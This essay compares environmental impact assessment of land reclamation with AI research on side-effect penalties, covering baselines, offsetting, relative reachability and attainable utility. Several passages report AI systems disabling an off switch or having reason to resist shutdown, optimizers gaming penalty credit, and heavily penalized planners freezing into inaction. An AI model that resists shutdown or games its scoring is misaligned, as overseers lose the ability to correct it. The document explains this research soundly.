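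Bernd Würsig, a marine mammal specialist whom the Airport Authority had hired, made a plainer forecast. In the South China Morning Post's *US consultant believes dolphins will return after third runway is built*, he said he was "positive" that the dolphins would come back once the disruption ended. He cited San Francisco Bay and Galveston Bay in Texas, which both lost their bottlenose dolphins during the 20th century and regained them after a cleanup and better regulation.

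The American bays are weak precedents for a runway. They recovered because people removed what had driven the dolphins away, whereas the fill in Hong Kong will stay. Recovery in the American bays was also slow. According to Würsig, dredging and reclamation kept dolphins out of San Francisco Bay from the 1930s to the 1980s. By that comparison, dolphins could still be absent from the Hong Kong site in the 2060s without proving the forecast wrong.

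The marine works were largely complete in 2022, and the three-runway system and the marine park both opened in November 2024. Airport Authority Hong Kong's *Update on the Implementation of Environmental Mitigation and Enhancement Measures* (2026) reports that the estimated number of dolphins rose in 2023 and 2024, then fell to 30 in 2025. That is about half the assessors' figure for 2012, but the comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different survey programs.

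The authority believes the drop in 2025 probably reflects the weather. Fourteen tropical cyclones affected Hong Kong that year, compared with seven in 2024 and five in 2023, and heavy rain and rough, cloudy water may have made the dolphins move or made them harder to see. It points out that survey crews recorded 466 dolphins in 2025, almost as many as the 490 in 2024. Photographs identify about 100 individuals a year in Hong Kong's western waters, and underwater microphones near the airport have picked up dolphins more often since 2022.

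These figures measure different things. The 466 includes the same animals many times over. The 100 are all the dolphins that visited during a year, including those that spend most of their time elsewhere. The 30 is an estimate of how many are present at a typical moment, and it comes from a method called line-transect sampling. A boat sails along fixed lines while observers record each group of dolphins, its size and its distance from the line. In its basic form, the calculation is

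N = A × n × s / (2 × w × L)

where A is the area of water, n the number of groups seen, s their average size, L the distance sailed and w the effective width of the strip that observers can search on each side. The observers work out w from how quickly sightings thin out with distance. If murky weather merely hid the more distant dolphins, both n and w would shrink and the estimate would stay about the same. For storms to explain the drop, dolphins must have left the area or escaped notice close to the boat.

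Crews may have missed dolphins in rough conditions, since the animals may spend less time at the surface then. But if crews missed a lot of them, it is odd that they recorded nearly as many as the year before. The microphones are a useful check because they don't depend on visibility, but they record the share of days with at least one detection. This share would rise if a few dolphins visited more often, just as it would if the population grew. The authority also treats increases and decreases differently. It cites the increases of 2023 and 2024 in support of an expected recovery, but attributes the decrease of 2025 to conditions. It rightly warns that a few years of data can't show either decline or recovery, which means that the increases can't show a recovery.

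In the South China Morning Post's *Dolphins offered a 'phoney' deal over Hong Kong airport's third runway*, a conservation society argued that the compensation, a park to be designated in 2023, would come after the damage was done and would not help bring the dolphins back. The park was not designated until 2024. Protecting water that dolphins could already use also doesn't replace the water they lost. It helps only if slower boats and less fishing allow the remaining area to support more dolphins. The park is nearly four times the size of the runway site, but that ratio doesn't show how many more dolphins it will support.

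No one can say how much of the decline the runway caused. Numbers were falling long before construction began. Work on the Hong Kong–Zhuhai–Macao Bridge had started nearby in 2011, including 138 hectares of permanent reclamation for a border crossing, so even the 2012 figure describes dolphins living beside a building site. The assessors also rated the risk of injury and death from high-speed ferries as high, and proposed slower speeds and different routes for ferries from the airport's own pier. Some dolphins may also have moved to mainland waters, as the assessors thought some had before. The forecast return has not happened so far, and because the forecast gave no date or number, no monitoring result could show whether it was right. The authority plans to continue its surveys until 2030.

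### Kansai's sinking island

Engineers can also misjudge the ground under a project. Kansai International Airport opened in 1994 on an artificial island in Osaka Bay. The weight of the fill squeezes water out of the clay below, and the clay shrinks. Builders sped this up in the soft upper layer with vertical sand drains, so that most of the sinking there would happen before they built the terminal. The drains didn't reach the older clay further down, which compressed more than the designers had expected and has kept compressing for decades. The island has sunk more than 13 meters on average since reclamation began.

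The 8.2 meters of early sinking is often compared with a forecast of 5.7 meters. This makes the engineers look worse than they were, because 5.7 meters was their most optimistic estimate. In case they were wrong, they also fitted the terminal's columns with jacks, so that workers could raise any column that sank faster than its neighbors. This approach suits sinking because it is slow, easy to measure and partly correctable. There was no comparable way to correct the harm to shorebirds.

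### Why the forecasts failed

*Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined 68 recent impact statements for many kinds of projects in British Columbia, California, Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland, and New Zealand. This breadth helps separate common causes of missed effects from those peculiar to one project. The study examined how assessors reached their conclusions and did not compare forecasts with outcomes, so its results can reveal weak reasoning but can't show that a particular forecast was wrong.

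| Possible cause | Best evidence | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that animals will relocate | Saemangeum: the ministry relied on it and the counts contradicted it | How many of the missing birds died |
| Effects beyond the study boundary | Saemangeum: great knots declined in Australia | Whether a wider study would have changed the forecast |
| Delays and thresholds | Kansai: the deep clay kept compressing | Whether the birds left once the tides fell below some threshold |
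| Cumulative loss | Saemangeum: a suggested refuge was itself due for reclamation | How much each project contributed, above all in Hong Kong |
| Attention fixed on the last disaster | Saemangeum: the debate after Lake Sihwa | Whether more attention would have led to a better bird forecast |
| Unexplained judgments of significance | Singh and colleagues' 68 statements | Whether the judgments were wrong |
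| The developer's interest | Saemangeum: the make-up of the expert committee | Whether it changed any forecast |

The evidence is strongest on relocation, because the ministry stated in advance its assumption that animals would move elsewhere, and other people tested it. The assumption is tempting for any assessor because it lets them leave a harm out of the assessment at no cost to the developer, and it sounds plausible because birds and dolphins can move.

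In most countries, an assessment ends by sorting impacts into significant and not significant, and decision-makers tend to concentrate on the significant ones. Every statement that Singh and colleagues examined relied on professional judgment for most or all of these decisions, and 69 percent did not clearly describe the criteria. The Hong Kong assessors, for example, described the lost habitat as small compared with the range of the estuary's 2,500 dolphins but significant for the 60 or so in Hong Kong. Both descriptions are accurate, so a reader's view of the project will depend on which group seems to matter more.

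Mitigation made the largest difference to the verdicts. About a fifth of the statements rated impacts both before and after mitigation. In these, assessors proposed remedies for 447 significant impacts and judged that 425 of the impacts, or 95 percent, would no longer be significant once the remedy was in place. Singh and colleagues found no statement that assessed both how well the remedies would work and how uncertain this was. Phrases such as "where feasible" also left open whether anyone would carry out some of the remedies. The researchers acknowledge that developers may drop or redesign the worst projects before writing a statement, which would be a more favorable explanation for the low number of significant impacts. But this wouldn't explain why the remaining remedies weren't tested.

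An optimizer would exploit credit given so freely. Suppose the planner in the invented bay can add an artificial wetland to design A, which subtracts 0.5 units from A's score, and the assessors record the wetland as making up for all 3 units of extra harm. A then scores 9.5 and beats B. If the wetland makes up for only half of the harm, A is worth 10 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 8, the same as B. If it makes up for less, the planner has chosen the worse design. A wide search would tend to find the remedy that gets the most credit for each unit it subtracts, and that may well be the one with the least evidence behind it.

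The evidence on delayed effects is good for slow physical and chemical processes. Nine of the statements concerned mines that might leak acid water, a problem that can last for decades or centuries after a mine closes. Only one of the nine covered a period that long, and most stopped within four years of the mine's closure. At Saemangeum, the three sites lost about 33,000 great knots in the first year after the seawall was closed and about 57,000 in the second, so monitoring that ended after one year would have missed most of the decline. Either a threshold or a gradual loss of shellfish might explain this pattern, and three annual counts can't show which.

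Even a conscientious developer has difficulty dealing with cumulative loss. Moores and colleagues report that South Korea lost more than 1 percent of its tidal flats each year for three decades. The developer of each new project could point to the flats that remained. None of the 68 statements proposed additional measures against cumulative impacts, and Singh and colleagues suggest that this may be because a developer controls only its own site. An AI planner working for one developer would be in the same position. Unless someone told it about the other projects, it would count a remaining mudflat as a refuge without knowing that every other planner along the coast was counting the same one.

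The limited study area is a weaker explanation for what was missed, because the ministry's 2003 forecast also covered the neighboring flats and was still wrong. Birds from Saemangeum did go missing at least 6,000 kilometers away, and local fishermen attributed new silt in the Geum Estuary to the wall, but studying a wider area helps only if someone then measures conditions there.

Lake Sihwa explains why people argued so much about phosphate, but it doesn't fully explain the mistake about the birds, because officials knew of that risk. Conservation organizations, including BirdLife International, began writing formal letters of concern to the ministry in 2001, five years before the closure. The ministry dismissed the risk and replied with its claim about relocation.

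The remaining possible cause is the developer's interest, which is easy to suspect but hard to prove. At Saemangeum, the ministry that wanted the land also made the forecast about the birds, and the corporation building the wall paid for the expert review. In Hong Kong, the optimistic specialist worked for the airport. But developers also paid for the Australian dredging assessments that overestimated coral loss, and a bias in their favor should have led to underestimates. Cautious regulators may explain the difference. To find out whether the developer's interest biased the forecasts, researchers would need forecasts for the same project from people with different funders, and none of these cases provides them.

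## Choosing the baseline: compared with what?

Hong Kong's dolphins were already declining before work on the third runway began. To judge the runway's effect, we could compare today's dolphin numbers with those before construction, or with the numbers we would expect today if the runway had never been built. The second comparison would probably attribute less of the decline to the runway.

The designer of an AI planner has to make the same choice. In the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues propose, the planner's score at each step is

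r − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

where r is the reward for the task, d is the deviation measure, a formula for the size of the difference between two states, and β sets how heavily that difference counts. There are several candidates for d, including relative reachability and attainable utility, but even a perfect d leads to bad plans if the baseline is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines.

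| Baseline | State used for comparison | Nearest counterpart in an environmental assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The bay on the day the planner began | The survey of existing conditions |
| Inaction from the start | The bay as it would be now if the planner had never acted | The "do nothing" scenario |
| Inaction from the previous step | The bay as it would be if the planner had skipped only its latest action | No standard one; a decision on whether to halt half-finished work comes closest |

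They tested the baselines in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares, where a program learns by trial and error which moves earn the highest score. For each penalty they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best, so a badly chosen weight doesn't explain the failures they found. A result of 1 means the program did what its designers wanted, and 0 means it did what they feared.

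### The bay as it was

In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer, who eats it if it arrives. The program earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. With no penalty it scored 0.8, so it usually left the dish alone. With a starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, it scored 0. An eaten dish can't be restored, so the penalty counted the meal as irreversible damage, and the program prevented it by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Both inaction baselines removed the problem, because the customer also eats the sushi when the program does nothing.

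Bays also change by themselves. Suppose a river makes the invented bay a meter shallower over 20 years, and the penalty is 2 units for each meter of difference from the bay's depth on the day the planner began. If dredging out the silt lowers the planner's score by 0.5 units, the planner still gains 1.5 units overall by dredging, although nobody asked it to and a salt marsh may have been spreading over the new mud.

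The survey of existing conditions creates the same problem if people treat it as a target. They still need it as a starting point for measuring change. The date of the survey also matters, because earlier damage becomes part of the baseline. In the Voordelta, the protected shallow sea off Rotterdam, the authorities decided to maintain nature in its "current deteriorated condition", according to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency.

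### The bay as it would have been

A "do nothing" baseline includes any silting that would happen anyway, so it gives the planner no reason to stop it. This baseline can also lead a program to undo the good it has done. In one gridworld, a vase moves along a belt and will break at the end, and the program earns 50 points for taking it off. The program scored 0.98 with no penalty, but several versions of the penalty that used inaction from the start as the baseline brought the score down to 0. The program took the vase off, collected the points and then put it back on the belt to break. It did this because the vase would have broken if the program had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation at every remaining step. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Versions that penalized only permanent losses of options avoided it, because taking a vase off a belt causes no such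 loss.

Suppose a planner earns 10 units for completing a flood barrier. Without the barrier, a storm five years later would flood a village, so a dry village differs from the baseline. If the penalty for that difference is 2 units, the planner scores 8 by keeping the gates shut and 10 by letting the water in. Letting the village flood scores higher because the objective rewards completing the barrier but not protecting the village.

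Rewarding the planner for every year the village stays dry would weaken this incentive. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes three drawbacks to this kind of solution. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may be large enough to make the planner ignore other harm. Second, many tasks have no clear point of completion. Third, a planner that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

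Undoing a change can do more harm the longer people have relied on it. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) therefore accepts some offsetting over short periods but warns against reversing old changes. For example, people have lived and farmed on the drained parts of the Zuiderzee for decades. A planner whose baseline was a world in which nobody had built the dike could reduce its penalty by flooding them.

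Krakovna and colleagues also gave their program a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, but assessors have to forecast this. For a bay, they need assumptions about storms, silt, fishing and what the neighbors build over the next 30 years, and any error in these assumptions becomes an error in the measured impact.

### The bay if work stopped now

Restarting the comparison at every step removes the reward for offsetting. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing more leaves it intact, so the program has no difference to erase by putting it back. Every penalty performed well in the vase world with this baseline.

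The comparison has to look ahead. If the program puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project two futures, one with the latest action and one without it, and assume the program does nothing further in either. They call these projections inaction rollouts.

The method relies on inaction being safe, which it often isn't. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so it carries no penalty.

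A half-built dike has the same problem. Suppose the invented bay covers 20 square kilometers and the tide rises by 2 meters. About 40 million cubic meters of water enter in a little over six hours, or roughly 1,800 cubic meters per second. Through an opening 2,000 meters wide and 5 meters deep, the average current is 0.18 meters per second. If the builders narrow the opening to 200 meters and the same volume gets through, the current reaches 1.8 meters per second. In practice the narrower gap would let in less water, but the current could still scour a sandy bed and undermine the ends of the dike.

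If work stops while the dike still has a gap, the current through the gap continues to do damage. With the previous-step baseline, dumping rock on a mussel bed there might carry no penalty, because the current would soon have destroyed the bed anyway, even though the planner's own dike created that current. Inaction from the start can also be unsafe. Lindner and colleagues mention a system that takes over a moving car, and a planner that inherits another contractor's half-built dike would be in a similar position.

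One proposal is for experts to define a safe default to replace inaction, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. It seems feasible for a dike. Engineers could specify how to leave the site safe, with rock on the seabed and the dike ends, and a gap wide enough for the tide. But they would have to do this again for each kind of project.

### Whether the steps add up

Comparing one step at a time might seem to miss harm that appears only after many steps. Suppose that the builders close the bay with ten sections of dike, and that design A's 3 extra units of harm occur only once the eighth section is in place, when too little tide reaches the mudflats. Let H(k) be the eventual harm if work stops after section k. H is 0 up to section 7 and 3 from section 8 onward. The penalty for each section is H(k) − H(k−1), and the ten penalties add up to

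[H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(10) − H(9)] = H(10) − H(0) = 3

The intermediate terms cancel, so the steps add up to the whole effect despite the threshold. Naiff and Goel report that Griffin and colleagues (2022) found a similar result for a penalty on the change in distance from a baseline at each step. The total penalty depends only on the system's final state and the baseline at that time.

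The total penalty is correct, but it may come too late to affect the choice. Assume again that A's land is worth 30 and its construction costs 20, spread evenly over the ten sections. A planner that scores the complete plan gives A 30 − 20 − 3 = 7 and picks the separate cells of design B, which score 8. A planner that counts only the penalty for the next section starts on A, because A scores 10 before the penalty and B scores 8. By the time it reaches section 8, it has spent 14. Finishing A then brings 30 − 6 − 3 = 21, while starting again with B brings 8, so the planner completes the worse design.

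The terms also cancel only if the rule counts every change in full. If it ignores changes below 2 percent, a coast that loses 1 percent of its tidal flats each year will lose about a quarter of them in 30 years with no recorded impact. If the rule squares each difference to discourage large changes, ten steps of size 1 add up to 10, while one step of size 10 counts as 100. An optimizer could then lower its penalty by dividing the same work into smaller steps. Responsibility is also hard to divide. If ten developers each build one section of the dike, the eighth gets the whole penalty.

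### Compensation for Rotterdam's Maasvlakte 2

Some offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that has to open the front door to go shopping. Wind may then knock over a vase, so the robot should close the door behind it. With the previous-step baseline, the robot receives the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. They suggest that a system should undo changes that were only a means to the task, like the open door, but not the results the task was meant to achieve, like saving a vase it was asked to rescue.

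Habitat compensation is meant to be the good kind of offsetting, because it makes up for lost habitat and leaves the new land in place. In 2008 Rotterdam began extending its port into the Voordelta with the Maasvlakte 2 land reclamation. Researchers monitored the compensation, and Prins, van der Meer and Herman published the final report in 2020. Van der Meer and van de Wolfshaar published a correction in 2024, *Corrigendum bij Prins, T, van der Meer, J & Herman, P. 2020*.

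Before construction, assessors expected the project to destroy up to 2,455 hectares of permanently submerged sandbanks, or 2.8 percent of that habitat in the Voordelta. They also expected the area's value as a feeding ground to fall by 5.9 percent for common terns, 3.1 percent for common scoters (a type of sea duck), and 1.7 percent for sandwich terns. To compensate, the government closed nearly 25,000 hectares to heavy beam trawlers, which drag nets and chains across the seabed, and set up resting areas for the birds. It also had to compensate for nitrogen pollution from the finished port, so builders created a new area of dunes in 2009, according to Informatiehuis Marien's *Environmental compensation for Maasvlakte 2*.

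The size of the protected area was based on earlier research, which had found that each pass of a beam trawl killed at least 10 percent of the characteristic bottom-dwelling animals. If ending the trawling improved the seabed by 10 percent, protecting 24,550 hectares would make up for the loss of 2,455 hectares.

The researchers could not observe what would have happened in the protected area without the ban, so they estimated it from a similar area where trawling remained legal. They measured both areas before and after the ban. If bottom life had grown by 15 percent in the protected area and 5 percent in the other, for example, they could have attributed the difference of 10 percentage points to the ban. This method works only if the two areas would have changed in the same way without the ban.

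The results did not support the calculation. The banned trawlers had hardly fished in the protected area before the ban, and they soon became rarer in the comparison area too. Shrimp fishing remained legal and increased, mainly in the protected area, so fishing gear disturbed the seabed there more than before. The total mass of bottom-dwelling animals rose there anyway, and fell in the comparison area as fishing declined. One possible reason is the American razor clam, an introduced species that burrows quickly and seems to survive the gear. Prins and colleagues concluded that the hoped-for compensation had not occurred, or at least that they couldn't attribute it to the measures.

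Compensation therefore needs its own inaction baseline. A planner could get credit only for trawling that would have happened without the ban, and there was very little. If it were credited for the 24,550 protected hectares, it would have lowered its penalty without improving the seabed.

The expected harm to the birds was also uncertain. Scoters could not have fed in the lost area, and sandwich terns had hardly used it. Common terns now had to fly farther for food, and a model predicted that 15 to 20 percent less energy would reach their chicks. The researchers found no decline in breeding success, but they caution that tern numbers vary too much from year to year for a decline as small as 1.7 percent to show in the data. In its response, Port of Rotterdam (2020) accepted a more definite conclusion than the evidence allows, that Maasvlakte 2 had not harmed the terns' feeding area, presence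 or breeding success.

A mistake in the baseline also affected the results for scoters. Midwinter counts in the Voordelta ranged from 100 to 9,000, so the researchers used a model to estimate how many ducks the area could feed. In the 2020 results, the estimates seemed lower in most years after 2008, though the difference was not statistically significant. Van der Meer and van de Wolfshaar later found that the estimates for 2004 and 2005, the "before" years, were still based on an older method and uncorrected data. When they recalculated those two years, the apparent decline disappeared.

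### Which effects belong to the project

Comparing a project with inaction counts everything that would be different without it, including what other people do in response. American law on environmental assessment requires less. A federal board approved a planned 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The board had studied the effects of building and running the railway, but had not fully analyzed the extra drilling at one end or the extra refining at the other. An appeals court found the study inadequate, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8-0 in May 2025.

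In the main opinion in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, Kavanaugh (2025) accepts that an assessment may have to cover a project's own effects even when they occur far away or years later, such as runoff that harms fish many miles downstream. But an agency need not study the effects of a separate project, even one that is foreseeable and would not exist without the first. He also says courts should defer to an agency's reasonable choice of where to draw the line. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, describe this as narrowing the required scope of reviews.

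Justice Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, reached the same result for a different reason. She reasoned that the board had no legal power to reject the railway because of harm others would do with the oil, so studying that harm could not have changed its decision. On this view, an agency with more power to prevent harm has a greater duty to study it. One board member had argued that the board did have the power to weigh the harm from drilling, because the railway's whole purpose was to increase oil production.

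In the invented bay, silt drifting from the site onto a distant reef could count under the ruling. A refinery that another company later built on the new land probably would not. If an AI planner were scored this way, it could improve its score by moving the most harmful work into a separate project. But if the score included everything other people did, the planner would gain by stopping them, like the program that took away the customer's sushi.

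Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) points out that courts may be reluctant to impose huge liability for a relatively minor action. But an impact statement only informs a decision and imposes no liability. A planner could likewise report the refinery to decision-makers but be penalized only for harm that its own choices could avoid. Under Sotomayor's reasoning, it would still have wide responsibility, because a planner that chooses the site and the design can avoid much more harm than the railway board could.

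### When doing nothing does harm

With an inaction baseline, a planner that does nothing gets a penalty of zero. This means only that it changed nothing, and doing nothing may still be a bad choice when the sea is rising or people have nowhere to live. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses the baseline as a reference for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging performance.

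Suppose that B does 1 unit of harm and a cautious designer gives harm ten times its normal weight. B then scores 8 − 10 = −2, and the planner does nothing, which scores 0. Now suppose that an old sea wall is failing and, without B, the villages around the bay will suffer 5 units of flood damage. Doing nothing is then worth −5, so B, at −2, is better even with the tenfold weight. The planner can account for this only if its objective includes the flood damage. For the same reason, the objective should include the value of new homes to people who lack them.

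In the training experiments in *RLVP* (2026), systems given a penalty but no reward for the task ended with a success rate of zero in every run. Lindner and colleagues expect a similar problem in places where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. Almost any action there counts as a large impact, so a strong penalty stops the planner from acting, while a weak one may fail to prevent real harm. The channels and shoals of a tidal inlet may be such a place.

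The argument that doing nothing would cause harm is also easy to abuse, because nobody can observe what would have happened without a project once it goes ahead, and the people who want the project often write the "do nothing" scenario. Planners should also compare the project with other ways of meeting the same need. If workers could repair the old sea wall for 1 unit and prevent all the flood damage without harming the bay, the repair would score −1, better than B's −2. For a housing shortage, the equivalent might be building more homes on existing land.

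## Measuring the size of an impact

Even with the right baseline, the planner needs a deviation measure d. Adding up physical change, the obvious candidate, gives odd results because a large change can matter less than a small one. Moving millions of cubic meters of sand across barren seabed may do little harm, whereas a short dike can stop the tide in a whole bay. Naiff and Goel describe an extreme case in which an AI system calculates that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would count as a far smaller impact than that shift.

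Researchers have therefore mostly measured impact by how a change affects what is still possible afterward. The best-known formulas date from 2018 to 2020.

### Lost states and lost goals

Krakovna and colleagues start with reachability, which expresses how easily a system can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N

Here N is the number of steps the journey takes, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. If γ is 0.99 and the journey takes 10 steps, R is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. If there is no way to get there, R is 0. The simplest deviation measure, unreachability, is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

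d = 1 − R(actual; baseline)

All three designs for the invented bay permanently bury some seabed, so each gets the maximum score of 1. Subtracting the same penalty from each leaves the closing dike (A) ahead of the separate cells (B) and the offshore island (C). The planner therefore never chooses B, whatever the penalty weight, and it builds nothing once the penalty exceeds 10.

Relative reachability fixes this by looking at every possible state, and not just the baseline:

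d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

S is the set of all states and |S| is the number of states. For each state s, the formula compares how easy it is to reach s from the baseline and from the actual state. It counts gains in reachability as zero and averages the losses over all states. Suppose the open bay could still develop in ten ways, and γ is 1. If A rules out eight of them and B rules out three, their impacts are 0.8 and 0.3.

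Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the system a set of auxiliary goals, which are extra scoring rules that it doesn't have to pursue. Q_i(s, a) is the highest total score the system could still earn on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing:

penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

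adjusted score = r − λ × penalty / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

As before, r is the reward for the task, and λ is the penalty weight. The division keeps the units of the auxiliary goals from affecting the result. The designers don't have to know the correct goal, because a system that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one. Spilling paint in a factory, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough.

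If a measure counts only losses in a system's abilities and not gains, it doesn't penalize the system for blocking its off switch. A system that has been switched off can't pursue any goal, so blocking the switch increases its ability to pursue nearly all of them. In the 2019 tests, the system disabled the switch when the measure counted only losses, and left it alone when the measure also counted gains. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar difference, but they warn that penalizing gains can also get in the way of improvements.

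Attainable utility preservation passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests, and relative reachability passed three. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of baseline and to counting gains as well as losses, and they expected relative reachability to pass all five with the same choices, so the results don't show that goals are a better basis than states. Using goals has a clearer advantage in computation, because relative reachability compares every pair of states, while attainable utility preservation needs only one learned estimate for each goal.

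The last of these measures is a reward for keeping later jobs possible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same place afterward. Apart from a factor for timing, the reward is

β × Σ F(i) × E[γ^max(N_i(actual), N_i(baseline))]

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, N_i is the number of steps it would take, E is the expected value and β is the weight. Suppose a task would take 10 steps from the baseline and γ is 0.99. If the system's work makes the task take 20 steps, its value falls from 0.90 to 0.82. If the work shortens it to 5 steps, the value stays at 0.90, because the formula uses the larger of the two step counts. In a world without chance events, the formula creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so it mainly adds a justification.

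### The Box world and SafeLife

In the Box gridworld, a box stands between the program and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right. The program can push it back but ends up on the other side of the box, so neither route allows an exact return to the starting state.

Krakovna and colleagues gave the program a score of 1 for the longer route and 0 for the corner. The program scored 0 when it had no penalty. It also scored 0 with the unreachability penalty, which gave both routes the maximum penalty. With either the relative reachability or the attainable utility penalty, it scored close to 1. These results held for all three baselines.

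The 2020 paper repeated the test and added harder puzzles, in which the program collects coins and boxes block its path. The table gives the average number of side effects per attempt.

| Added to the score | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for staying able to return to the start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future-task reward, calculated exactly | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
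| Future-task reward, estimated by a neural network | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Coins disappear when the program collects them, so collecting the first coin makes the starting state unreachable. After that, the second method gives the program no reason to protect the boxes. The first load of sand would have the same effect in a bay. The exact future-task reward prevented every side effect but needed too much memory to use with three boxes. With the estimated reward, about a third of the damage still occurred.

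Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a much larger test in *SafeLife 1.0*. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbors they have. The program being tested earns points for building or removing certain patterns. It earns nothing for green patterns, and it can disturb some patterns just by coming near them. The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end with where they would have been without the program. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that relative reachability and attainable utility needed further research before anyone could use them in worlds of this kind.

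In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal that they generated automatically. The program first acted at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress each observation into one number, which served as the score for the auxiliary goal.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
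|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The method reduced side effects in all four tasks and lowered the reward in only one. A program given a cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting state, did less damage in two of the static tasks but earned less reward. It usually earned nothing when new cells appeared at random.

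Turner and colleagues ran these comparisons on the levels used for training. In separate tests, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. At a high enough penalty weight, the program stopped moving.

The green cells were also part of the picture the network compressed, so a goal generated from that picture could depend on them. If a planner's model of a bay has no variable for birds, none of its auxiliary goals can depend on birds, however many goals the planner generates. Designers who use random goals may not have to list harms, but they still have to make sure the model includes whatever could be harmed.

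### Measures since 2020

Later work has moved away from gridworlds and, in some cases, away from the system's own abilities. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the machine can still do. They measure what people can still do. For each person and each possible goal g, C_g is roughly the probability that the person attains the goal, discounted for delay. The person's power is

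I = log₂ Σ C_g²

so someone who can reliably attain any one of 8 goals has a power of 3. The formula for a group gives extra weight to people with little power. In its simplest form it is −log₂ Σ 2^(−I), with the sum taken over everyone.

Suppose a fisher and a landowner on the bay can each attain 8 goals, which gives each a power of 3 and the group a score of 2. If a project leaves the fisher with 2 goals and the landowner with 32, their powers become 1 and 5. The average power is still 3, but the group score falls to about 0.9. A simple average would miss this kind of harm, which is common in reclamation because the people who lose the water are rarely the ones who get the land. The score counts birds only as part of what people might want. Heitzig and Potham's paper is theoretical, and they leave tests to a companion paper.

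In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could grant favors that sometimes harmed an absent team. Penalizing harmful favors made the agents safer, but partly by making them less cooperative. An automatic check that reported errors to the agents worked better. Harmful favors fell from 43.9 percent to 25.5 percent when the check named the edited files, and to 20.7 percent when it identified the code responsible. The overall rate of favors rose from 77.5 percent to 82.5 and 87 percent, respectively. Such feedback suits software, where a broken test shows up quickly. A planner that closed a bay might wait years for a comparable signal, and by then it could not undo the work.

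*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) uses labels instead of a distance. Every software tool carries one of four labels: pure (it only calculates), read, write or destructive. The label depends on the tool's consequences, so sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it. A checker replays the record of the agent's actions and confirms, for example, that the user approved every destructive step. Such rules are easy to verify, but like unreachability, they don't measure how large an effect is. Placing one load of sand and closing the last gap in a dike would probably get the same label.

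### Five uses of one bay

A planner for a real bay could work from a short list of what people want to use the bay for. The table scores five such uses from 0 to 10 under each design.

| Use of the bay | Do nothing | A: closing dike | B: separate cells | C: offshore island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 8 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Shorebirds | 9 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Navigation | 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Flood storage | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
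| Farming | 0 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| **Average loss, ignoring gains** | 0 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| **Average absolute change** | 0 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Under A, the first four uses lose 7, 8, 4 and 1 points, an average loss of 4.0 across all five uses. Averaging absolute changes also counts the 9 points that farming gains, which raises the result to 5.8. But farmland may be the whole purpose of the project, so this version may penalize the planner for doing what it was asked to do. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalizes only losses, averaging the negative changes across several measures of value.

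For a planner that also controls machinery, ignoring gains would bring back the off-switch problem if the measure covered the planner's own abilities. The table covers what the bay provides, and none of its rows improves when the planner avoids shutdown. Average loss therefore seems the better choice here, as long as a separate rule protects people's ability to stop the work.

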